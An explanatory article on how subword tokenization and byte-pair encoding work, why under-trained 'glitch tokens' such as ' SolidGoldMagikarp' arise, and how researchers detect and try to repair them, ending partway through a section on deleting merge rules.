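# How subword tokenization causes hidden failures in language models

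## What does a language model receive instead of letters?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The network can compute only with numbers, so a separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into chunks, often a word or part of a word, and passes the model a number for each chunk. Each numbered chunk is a token, and the fixed list of all the tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026). The model also outputs token numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

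Most users never notice this step, but some failures start here, and they are baffling in models that write so fluently. A model may write a competent essay on fruit farming and then miscount the letters in "strawberry". In these failures, the output depends on token numbers in a way that the meaning of the text does not justify. Different token numbers for "Polish" and "polish" are useful because the words mean different things. Problems arise when the model handles two inputs with the same meaning differently, or when a task depends on information, such as spelling, that the numbers leave out.

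### From the screen to the network

Before GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose tokenizer became the pattern for most later ones, receives the text "Hello world", the computer already stores its eleven characters, counting the space, as numbers. Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns a number to every character it covers, such as 72 for H, 101 for e and 32 for the space. UTF-8, the usual storage format, writes each Unicode number as one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. For plain English letters, the byte equals the Unicode number, so H is the single byte 72. The letter é has the Unicode number 233 and takes two bytes, 195 and 169. Most emoji take four bytes.

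The tokenizer first splits the text into word-like pieces according to a fixed pattern, and no token can span two pieces. Here the pieces are "Hello" and " world", with the space attached to the second. The patterns vary between model families. *TokDrift* (2025) lists the common choices: runs of letters stay together as words, punctuation splits off (sometimes with a leading space), and digits form short groups, often of one to three. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, also splits off English endings such as 's. One coding model, CodeQwen-1.5, skips this splitting step.

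Inside each piece, the tokenizer joins bytes into larger units until no joining rule applies. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Hello world" into two numbers, 15496 for "Hello" and 995 for " world". The network receives only these numbers. They are labels, and nothing in 15496 indicates that the word has five letters or begins with H. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in which "book" is token 3092 and "cook" is token 171691, so the numbers don't show that the two words differ by only one letter.

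The network first looks up each number in a table. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one per token, and row 15496 holds the list of numbers the model has learned for "Hello". This list, called the token's embedding, contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training moves the embeddings of tokens that occur in similar contexts closer together, so "cat" ends up nearer to "dog" than to "democracy". An embedding therefore mainly reflects how people use a token. It can also carry information about spelling, but only to the extent that this information helped the model predict its training text.

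Later layers of the network update these lists based on the surrounding text. The model then assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks an entry, appends its number to the sequence, and repeats the process.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The joining rules come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method behind most current vocabularies. Gage (1994) introduced it in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* as a way to save disk space. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file, replaces every occurrence with a byte that the file does not use, and repeats. It chooses pairs only by frequency, regardless of what the file is about. In Gage's example, ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, then XYYD when Y replaces XC. This reduces nine symbols to four, plus a small table for undoing the replacements.

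Two decades later, BPE proved useful in machine translation. Translation networks worked with fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no good way to handle any other word. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that of 100 rare words in its German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, which a translator could often work out from their parts. Single characters would have covered every word, but they would have made sequences much longer than whole words did, and longer sequences take more computation. BPE produced units between the two, and the number of joins controlled how long those units were.

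Their sample code uses a corpus small enough to work through on paper. It contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The code also adds an end-of-word symbol, which the following run leaves out. Every word starts as separate letters. Each round counts all adjacent pairs, weighted by word frequency, and joins the most frequent pair. Ties go to the pair that appears first in the corpus.

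| Round | Pair | Count | New token | Corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 6 + 3 = 9 | es | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 6 + 3 = 9 | est | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 5 + 2 = 7 | lo | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 5 + 2 = 7 | low | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

Each row is a merge rule, and the order of the rules matters. The pair w + e initially occurs 8 times, which puts it ahead of l + o as a candidate for merging. Round 1 then absorbs the second e of "newest" into "es", which reduces the count for w + e to 2, so "we" never becomes a token.

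The vocabulary now has 14 entries, the ten letters of the corpus and four merged tokens. Vocabulary size is calculated the same way for real tokenizers. GPT-2's 50,257 entries are 256 single bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one marker for the end of a text.

To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer replays the rules in the order in which BPE learned them. Take "lowest", which the corpus does not contain:

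- Start: l, o, w, e, s, t
- Rule 1: l, o, w, es, t
- Rule 2: l, o, w, est
- Rule 3: lo, w, est
- Rule 4: low, est

The rules split "lowest" into two sensible tokens, "low" and "est". If the word is capitalized, and the starting alphabet includes L, rules 1 and 2 still produce "est", but rule 3 doesn't apply because it joins only a lowercase l to an o. Rule 4 needs the output of rule 3, so it doesn't apply either. "Lowest" therefore becomes four tokens, "L", "o", "w" and "est", and only "est" also appears in the split of "lowest".

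The split into "low" and "est" matches the word's meaningful parts partly by luck. BPE chooses tokens by frequency, and frequent strings only sometimes line up with units of meaning. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable", as leerob notes in *Tokenization*, though "belie" and "vable" are not meaningful parts of the word.

### "Strawberry", six ways

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a free library named tiktoken. When "strawberry" is at the very start of a text, GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717 (legoktm, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, 2024). Small changes around the word produce other splits, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists several of them.

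| Text | Tokens under cl100k_base |
|---|---|
| strawberry | str, aw, berry |
| strawberry, with a space in front | a single token, space included |
| Strawberry | Str, aw, berry |
| Strawberry, with a space in front | a single token, space included |
| .strawberry | .str, aw, berry |
| 'strawberry | 's, tr, aw, berry |

The odd result in the last row comes from the first split into word-like pieces. The pattern treats an apostrophe followed by s as an English ending, as in "dog's", and splits it off, even though here the apostrophe is an opening quotation mark and the s is the first letter of the fruit's name.

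In running text, a word usually has a space before it, so "strawberry" is more often a single token than split into three. The same is true of GPT-4o's newer tokenizer, in which " strawberry" with its leading space is token 101830, according to the post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*. Explanations that attribute the model's mistakes to the split into "str", "aw" and "berry" therefore often describe a split that the question would not have produced.

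Other model families behave the same way, though each splits words differently. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) compares several. Llama 3 encodes "Running" as one token and "RUNNING" as two, "RUN" and "NING", while Google's Gemma 2 keeps both whole. Both tokenizers split "RuNnInG" into five tokens. Capitalization can also change most of the tokens in a sentence. In an example from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Gemma 2's tokenizer splits "This is a string, or is it?" into nine text tokens, and only four of them remain when some letters are capitalized at random.

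A vocabulary thus holds many entries for what a reader would call one word. Rabe and colleagues count eleven for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, differing in capitals, spaces and the like. They accept that the model needs some way to tell these variants apart, but consider it wasteful that the model has to learn the spelling separately for each one, since nothing in the numbering connects them. The problem is worse in languages with many word endings. In the paper's list, the forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high) use 19 different tokens, not counting variants with capitals or spaces.

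### Canonical and non-canonical tokenizations

The same text can also be split into different tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer turns "penguin" into [p, enguin], but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so [peng, uin] spells the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses this example to distinguish canonical from non-canonical tokenizations. A tokenization of a text is any sequence of vocabulary entries that yields the text when joined end to end. The canonical tokenization is the one the tokenizer produces, here [p, enguin]. All others, such as [peng, uin], are non-canonical.

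The toy vocabulary allows three ways to write "low" (l, o, w; lo, w; low) and three ways to write "est". No token spans the boundary between them, so "lowest" has 3 × 3 = 9 tokenizations, only one of which is canonical. Each further stretch of text multiplies the number, so a whole sentence has an enormous number of tokenizations.

Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the resulting text may therefore produce different tokens. For example, [lo, w, est] decodes to "lowest", which encodes to [low, est]. In the other order, encoding a text and then decoding the tokens returns the original text, as OpenAI demonstrates for "hello world" in the instructions for its library. Some other tokenizers clean up spaces or characters before encoding, so decoding returns the cleaned-up text.

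A model writes its answer token by token, and usually nothing forces it to choose the canonical sequence, which is the one the tokenizer would produce for the same text. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that output a separate space followed by "Saturday", although the vocabulary has a single token for the two together. A person reading the answer cannot tell the difference. How much such changes alter a model's behaviour has to be measured, and it depends on the model and the split.

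### Bytes, control tokens and the order of construction

In BPE as Sennrich and colleagues described it, a character that never occurred in the tokenizer's training text had no token. GPT-2 and its descendants solve this by starting their merges from the 256 possible byte values, so any text can be tokenized. Land and Bartolo report in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that the tokenizers of the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families instead start from characters and keep a reserve token for each byte. In either case, a character without its own token can still reach the model as raw bytes, which is called byte fallback. A rare Chinese character that takes three bytes in UTF-8 may arrive as three tokens, none of which represents a character by itself. To print that character, the model has to produce all three in the right order.

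Some tokens, called control tokens, don't represent ordinary text. Developers add them by hand to mark structure, such as the start of a text or the point where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They normally bypass the splitting and merging described above. In the Gemma 2 sentence about a string, a control token with the number 2 comes before the nine text tokens and marks the beginning of the sequence. A chat reaches the model as one long row of numbers, and control tokens are the main thing separating one speaker from another.

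Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. They run BPE on a sample of text, then train the network on text converted by the finished tokenizer. Land and Bartolo point out that the sample is usually much smaller than the model's training data and ideally, though not always, resembles it. Sometimes developers reuse a tokenizer from another project. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, while GPT-NeoX's developers built a new one from the same dataset they used to train their model.

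Changing a tokenizer after training is awkward because each row of the embedding table belongs to a particular token number. Companies therefore keep the same tokenizer for years. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) shows that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 share one. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it updated the tokenizer and said that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The developer Simon Willison measured 1.46 times as many on the model's own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a chat. Tokenizers differ even more between model families. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens, so a failure that depends on one particular split may not appear in another model.

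Because the tokenizer is built first, a string can also be common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text used to train the model. The string then has a token number and a row in the embedding table, but the model has had almost no chance to learn the values in that row.

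## What are glitch tokens, and why do they exist?

Under-trained tokens are vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. They can go unnoticed for years because hardly anyone types the strings they stand for. When someone does, the model may be unable to repeat, spell or explain the string. A token that makes a model fail at such simple tasks is called a glitch token.

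### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the best-known glitch tokens by accident, as described in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, while developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Their method relied on related tokens having similar embeddings, so they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. That token should have been typical of its cluster, but the same few strings kept coming up regardless of the cluster's topic, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

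These tokens lay very close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was about 0.06 from the average, while a typical token was about 1.0 away. Web searches for the strings explained little, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT about them. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

An older instruction-following version of GPT-3 behaved more strangely. Rumbelow and Watkins tried twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. For "StreamerBot" the model answered "You're a jerk", and for " guiActiveUn" it sometimes answered "You are a banana". In other cases it said it couldn't hear, or spelled out an unrelated word. They had set the software to always pick the most probable token, which should give the same answer on every run, but the answers varied. They guess that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny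 rounding errors determined which one was picked.

The answers also depended on the model. A thread from a few days before the post, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), reports that ChatGPT reliably output "distribute" while a slightly older OpenAI model output "disperse". By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer failed on these strings, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

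The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), rules out the possibility that the strings are hard to copy just because they look like gibberish. Its prompt showed a model three strings, each followed by its copy, and then a fourth string to copy.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 copied (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 copied (51%) | 98 | 94 |
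| GPT-J | 17 copied (20%) | 100 | 100 |

Random letters and digits caused little trouble because the tokenizer breaks them into short tokens that appeared many times in the model's training data. But the tokenizer turns " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a single number, 43453, which the model can't use unless it learned what that number represents during training.

### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit user. He and several others whose names became tokens were prolific posters in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. The post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces their names to the forum's table of top contributors. The token for one of them, davidjl123, is " davidjl", without the digits.

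Other strings came from equally narrow sources. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShipAvailable" came from the page code of an online shop, where the researchers found them in a listing for a dress. Ten tokens came from files of the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and another group, including " Leilan" and " Mechdragon", came from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The researchers never found a source for "?????-?????-".

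BPE chooses tokens only by frequency, so a string that one website repeats thousands of times can become a token as easily as a common word. The vocabulary has tokens for "ÃÂ" repeated to lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, because BPE repeatedly merges pairs of identical tokens in a long run of the same characters.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggest, as a partial explanation, that OpenAI then trained its models on more carefully selected text, which left out much of this material. Some of the tokens were probably not left out entirely. GPT-3's answers about " petertodd", the username of a Bitcoin developer, often mention cryptocurrency, so the model must have learned something about him.

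### How a token stays unlearned

A token has to work both as input and as output, and too little training harms each in a different way.

On the input side, the network uses row 43453 of the embedding table only when token 43453 is in the text. Training then adjusts that row slightly to improve the prediction. If the token never appears in the training text, the input side contributes no adjustments, and the row keeps roughly its random starting values, apart from any general shrinking that the training procedure applies. When a user later types the string, the network receives values it was not trained to process.

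The output side takes a little mathematics. At each position the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Every token i has an output embedding eᵢ of the same length, which in many models is the same row as its input embedding. The token's score is lᵢ = eᵢ · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and its probability is

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

Training tries to reduce the loss L = −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next. Written out, L = −lₜ + log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). Its derivative with respect to the score lᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Because lᵢ = eᵢ · h, it follows that

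∂L/∂eᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h.

Training moves each row in the opposite direction. Suppose there are only three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The first row moves by +0.4h and the others by −0.3h and −0.1h, all multiplied by the same small step size. The correct token's row moves in the direction of h, and the other rows all move in the direction of −h.

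A token's row moves towards h only when that token is the correct next one, as ordinary tokens sometimes are. The rows of tokens that never come next only move away from h, so they drift in similar directions and end up resembling each other.

This is usually called the "common enemy effect", but *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the explanation leaves out the size of the moves. A token with a probability near zero barely moves. The moves also add up to zero, as in the example (0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1), so plain gradient descent leaves the average embedding where it is. But most developers use the Adam algorithm, which rescales each row's step according to the size of that row's recent gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps relative to those of common tokens, and the moves no longer cancel out. In the paper's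 smallest models, the average embedding ended up 1.10 from zero with ordinary Adam and 0.02 from zero when all tokens shared one scale.

The final embeddings of under-trained tokens also depend on their starting values, so their positions differ between models. In GPT-2 small and GPT-J, many of these tokens are close to the average embedding. In GPT-2 XL, they are among the farthest from it, at a distance of about 3.3, compared with 1.8 for a typical token. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that different starting values may explain this difference.

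### Why "distribute"?

A badly placed output row can make a token impossible for a model to write, even if the model reads it correctly. The model writes a token only when its hidden state h scores higher with that token's row than with any other. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and three tokens are at 1, 2 and 3. The token at 3 scores highest if h is positive, and the token at 1 scores highest if h is negative. The token at 2 never scores highest because it lies between the others.

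The same can happen in hundreds of dimensions to a token surrounded by other tokens. When h was replaced with random values, 510 tokens in the vocabulary never scored highest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had classed as truly weird. In a control run with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, the model has to print something else in place of a surrounded token, and "distribute" may have been the neighbour that scored highest. The other 48 weird tokens need a different explanation, perhaps on the input side.

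### Bytes, leftovers and reserved rows

The Reddit names are under-trained because the tokenizer and the model learned from different text, but many under-trained tokens would exist even if the text were identical. Land and Bartolo examined a wide range of models and found several groups of such tokens that recur across them.

Some glitch tokens are single bytes. A vocabulary that starts from all 256 possible byte values includes 13 that UTF-8 never uses. Valid text can't contain those bytes, so their tokens never appear in the model's input. All 13 are among the 50 GPT-J tokens nearest the average embedding. Vocabularies that start from characters and use bytes only for characters they lack also have unused byte tokens, because a plain letter such as H already has its own token.

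A larger group consists of fragments left over from longer merges. The toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" contains some. By the end of the merging, every "es" in the corpus is part of "est", every "lo" is part of "low", and the letters l, o, s and t no longer appear as separate tokens. If a model were trained on that corpus, 6 of the 14 tokens in its vocabulary would never appear in its training data.

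Real vocabularies contain the same kind of leftover. GPT-2's has "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" as tokens 40240, 40241 and 40242. BPE made them in three successive rounds, and the shorter two were little more than steps toward the longest. Another GPT-2 token, " practition", appears 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the model's training data, mostly in misspellings. Nearly everywhere else the string occurs, the tokenizer merges it into " practitioner" or " practitioners". Newer vocabularies have leftovers too, such as GPT-4o's token "CHANTABILITY", the end of the legal term "MERCHANTABILITY". GPT-4o has spelled that token as "Chanceability".

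Finally, developers add entries by hand. Some are control tokens reserved for future use, and others only pad the table to a convenient size. GPT-J has 143 of these padding entries, which extend its table from 50,257 rows to 50,400. Ordinary text doesn't normally produce them, so users rarely see them.

### Spam in GPT-5's vocabulary

Glitch tokens have persisted in models released after GPT-3. In 2025, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word "ауааԥсыра" (population), GPT-5 replied with "ആളുകൾ", which means "people" in Malayalam. The reply was the wrong word but close in meaning, which suggests that the model had learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it. By January of that year, people had also reported anomalous tokens in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

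OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's embeddings, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Anyone can search the gpt-oss embeddings for suspicious entries and then try those strings on GPT-5. The vocabulary contains a lot of Chinese spam, including phrases that translate as "watch explicit videos free" and "winning the lottery every day", along with the names of gambling and pornography sites.

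Many of the spam strings and Abkhaz words have unusually long rows in the gpt-oss embedding table. Their lengths are around 200, not far below the longest among the English tokens, which is 247 for " accordingly". This is surprising because training routinely shrinks values that nothing else maintains, so one would expect an unused row to be short, meaning that its values are close to zero. The table does also have a group of very short rows.

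Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's results suggest a possible reason. In their small models, ordinary Adam gave rare tokens longer embeddings than common ones, with correlations between frequency and length of −0.47 to −0.66. When all tokens shared one scale, the correlation became strongly positive. If gpt-oss behaves similarly, a long row could belong to a token that appeared a few times in training, and only the short rows to tokens that never appeared. The comparison is loose, though, because their models used one table for both input and output.

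GPT-5's answers support the idea that it had seen some of these strings. Since the model receives only a token number, it can translate a glitch token correctly only if it learned about that token in training. In one test, models were asked to translate Chinese tokens with very long embeddings and name the language of each, four times per token. Of the 49 strings with published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, a useful control because it has a different tokenizer, was always right, so the strings themselves are not hard to translate.

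Glitch tokens can therefore reveal something about training data that a company keeps secret. GPT-5's training text evidently included some phrases from pornography and gambling sites, though not necessarily the sites themselves. Strings that the models recognized more often tended to have more search hits on the code-sharing site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45), where some projects keep lists of phrases to block. GitHub may have been the source, or these strings may be more common everywhere. Failure to recognize a string is weaker evidence about the training data than success, because a string can appear there once or twice without the model learning anything useful from it.

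### How common are they?

Published estimates of the share of glitch tokens in a model's vocabulary range from a fraction of a percent to almost a fifth. Most of this variation comes from different definitions of "glitch token".

Rumbelow and Watkins ran into the problem early. They asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the ones it failed to repeat, and 374 still caused trouble. They called 241 of these "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT turned "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "bsite" into "website". It could write these fragments, but it strongly tended to complete the word. Only the other 133 made the models stall, insult the user or produce something unrelated.

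Land and Bartolo prompted a model to repeat a token and counted the token as under-trained only if the model's highest probability for it stayed below 1%. They usually tested only tokens whose embeddings already looked suspicious. The test confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. In other models, the share was typically between 0.1% and 1%. Limiting the test to suspicious tokens doesn't seem to have missed a much larger number. When they tested all 49,575 tokens of the open model OLMo, 191 failed, again about 0.4%.

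*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines glitch tokens much more broadly. A token counts as one if the model fails to repeat it exactly, to spell it character by character, or to state how many characters it has. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 11.86% to 19.50% of the vocabulary in ten models. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026, roughly forty times the number Land and Bartolo found in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

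Tang and colleagues also report what happens when they drop some of the tasks. The table gives the results for four of the ten models. The first three columns of figures are shares of the vocabulary.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three | Share of these that fail only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
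| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 29.5% |

Across all ten models, an average of 21.63% of the glitch tokens fail only the length task. Removing them still leaves most of the gap. The repetition task alone flags around 7% to 10% of each vocabulary, many times more than Land and Bartolo found with their own repetition test.

The remaining difference probably lies in the scoring. If a model gives "ignty" a probability of 30% and "sovereignty" 60%, it prints "sovereignty". Tang and colleagues count that as a failure because the output doesn't match "ignty". Land and Bartolo don't, because 30% is far above their 1% threshold. Their test finds tokens that a model can hardly produce, while Tang and colleagues' test also includes tokens that it merely tends to get wrong.

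The broad count also partly measures how capable a model is. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same vocabulary, but the smaller model fails on 6,148 more tokens, so the vocabulary alone can't explain the extra failures. The length task is especially open to this objection, because a model may know a token well and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the failures look specific to particular tokens. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that is generally poor at counting could still manage short tokens and fail on long ones.

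Still, the broad definition captures failures that matter outside the test. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 of their glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in questions about names, copying tasks and unfinished code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. When the models received the same strings as different tokens, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the original tokens were responsible for many of the errors. Some of the affected strings are quite ordinary. Asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described a library of icons for websites. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

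## How are glitch tokens found and repaired?

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to prompt a model with every entry in its vocabulary, but this is slow. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, averaged almost 27 hours per model across five small open models. Most detectors therefore use a signal that takes less compute to pick out suspicious tokens, and prompt the model only with those. Repair methods then change either the model or the tokens it receives.

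### Land and Bartolo's pipeline

Land and Bartolo's method starts with the tokenizer alone. It decodes each token to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result isn't the original token ID, the token is unreachable, meaning ordinary text never produces it. This check is good at exposing configuration mistakes. In Cohere's Command R models, it flagged more than 1,400 emoji tokens that someone had added by hand and that the models had clearly never learned.

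Leftover fragments pass the check because a fragment such as " practition" is encoded back to the same token when it stands alone. The check also can't handle tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes, since these don't decode to valid text. Land and Bartolo list these partial-character tokens separately and exclude both them and the unreachable tokens from the later steps.

The second step looks for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of tokens known to be unused, such as padding entries. It relies on the drift described in the previous section, which leaves the output rows of such tokens pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of the known unused tokens to get a reference u. They then compute the cosine distance between u and each token's output embedding eᵢ:

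dᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance depends only on direction. If u is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) points the same way and has a distance of 0, while (4, −3) is at right angles to u and has a distance of 1. The tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

Most models in the study have separate tables for input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo used a simpler signal, the length of the input embedding, which is often close to zero for unused tokens.

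The distance signal requires someone to first identify a set of unused tokens. The length signal works only if the unused rows started small or shrank during training. An early version of OLMo was trained without this shrinking, so it required the distance signal instead. The length signal would also miss the Chinese spam tokens in gpt-oss, whose rows are unusually long.

The embeddings only rank the tokens, so the last step tests the most suspicious 2% by prompting the model. Three prompts each make the token the obvious continuation. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives many examples. A token counts as under-trained only if the model assigns it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

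On OLMo, the top 2% (993 tokens) contained 175 of the 191 tokens that failed in the full test, so the shortcut missed 16. It may miss far more in other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83%) failed, so many tokens just below the cutoff would probably have failed too.

The prompts also misclassify some tokens. Because the 1% threshold is strict, a token can pass even though the model often garbles it. A well-trained token can also fail. Jamba, a model from AI21, has clearly learned the control token that marks the start of a text, yet it never gives that token a probability above about one in 100 million, probably because the token appears only in its input and it never has to produce it.

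The embeddings of closed models aren't public, so Land and Bartolo had to guess candidate glitch tokens from published tokenizers, for instance by looking for long tokens contained in even longer ones. They then asked each model to reformat a Python list of "passwords" without changing any of them. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 altered some of the strings. The strings that caused errors in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

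### Detectors based on other signals

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, observed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests a 5% sample of each cluster. It keeps the clusters with enough failures, regroups their tokens and repeats until the set stops shrinking. GlitchHunter can easily miss a glitch token surrounded by normal ones, because the sample may not include it. The study also introduced the repetition, spelling and length tasks that later work adopted.

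GlitchProber detects glitch tokens from a model's activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues found that glitch tokens produce unusual activations, especially in the later layers. Their tool prompts the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary, records the activations and trains a small classifier to tell failures from successes. The classifier then screens the other 90%, and the tool prompts the model to repeat each flagged token.

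The signal in Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), *GlitchMiner*, is the model's uncertainty when it should repeat a token t. They measure this as entropy:

H(t) = −Σᵥ P(v | t) log P(v | t),

where P(v | t) is the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry v as its next token. If the model is certain, the entropy is 0. If it divides its probability evenly among four tokens, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

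Calculating this exactly would take a run of the model for every token, so GlitchMiner uses an estimate. It starts from one token, t₀, and calculates the gradient ∇H(t₀), which describes how the entropy would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. It can then estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens from their embeddings alone:

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − eₜ₀).

The tool tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose actual entropy is highest, and repeats. It would probably be slow to find tokens that make a model confidently wrong. For example, ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", so its entropy was presumably low.

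GlitchQuiz relies only on the model's answers. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, using varied wordings of the repetition, spelling and length questions, and report that it detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods. In the largest published run, Tang and colleagues tested every entry in ten vocabularies on the three tasks for their GlitchPatch study.

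In the table, precision is the share of reported tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the detector finds.

| Detector | Signal | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Direction or length of embeddings | OLMo's vocabulary | 175 of 191 found |
| GlitchHunter | Clusters of embeddings | 8 open models | 99.44% precision, 63.20% recall |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 5 open models | 100% precision, 64.47% recall |
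| GlitchMiner | Entropy | 10 open models | 612.0 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 checked |
| GlitchQuiz | Answers to questions | 10 open models | 265,098 tokens flagged |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different models and different definitions of a glitch token. GlitchProber has perfect precision by design, since its last step is the same repetition test that defines a glitch token in that study. The GlitchPatch study has no recall figure for GlitchQuiz because it defines a glitch token as one that fails the quiz.

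Detectors also tend to do worse in other people's tests. GlitchHunter's recall was 63.20% on its developers' eight models but only 26.52% on the five models that Zhang and colleagues used. In the GlitchMiner study, GlitchHunter's first 1,000 tokens contained an average of 40.9 glitch tokens, compared with 553.9 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's method is small and varies. On Llama 3.1 8B, GlitchMiner had found 568 glitch tokens after 1,000 tokens, compared with 664 for Land and Bartolo's method, but after 2,000 it was ahead by 1,164 to 935. Land and Bartolo's older method is therefore still a good first choice for anyone who has the model's weights.

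### Why deleting a merge rule fails

Most glitch tokens exist because of a merge rule, so an obvious repair is to delete the rule. The tokenizer then splits the string into shorter tokens, which the model has probably learned better. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models by deleting the final merge rule behind every glitch token.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
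| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
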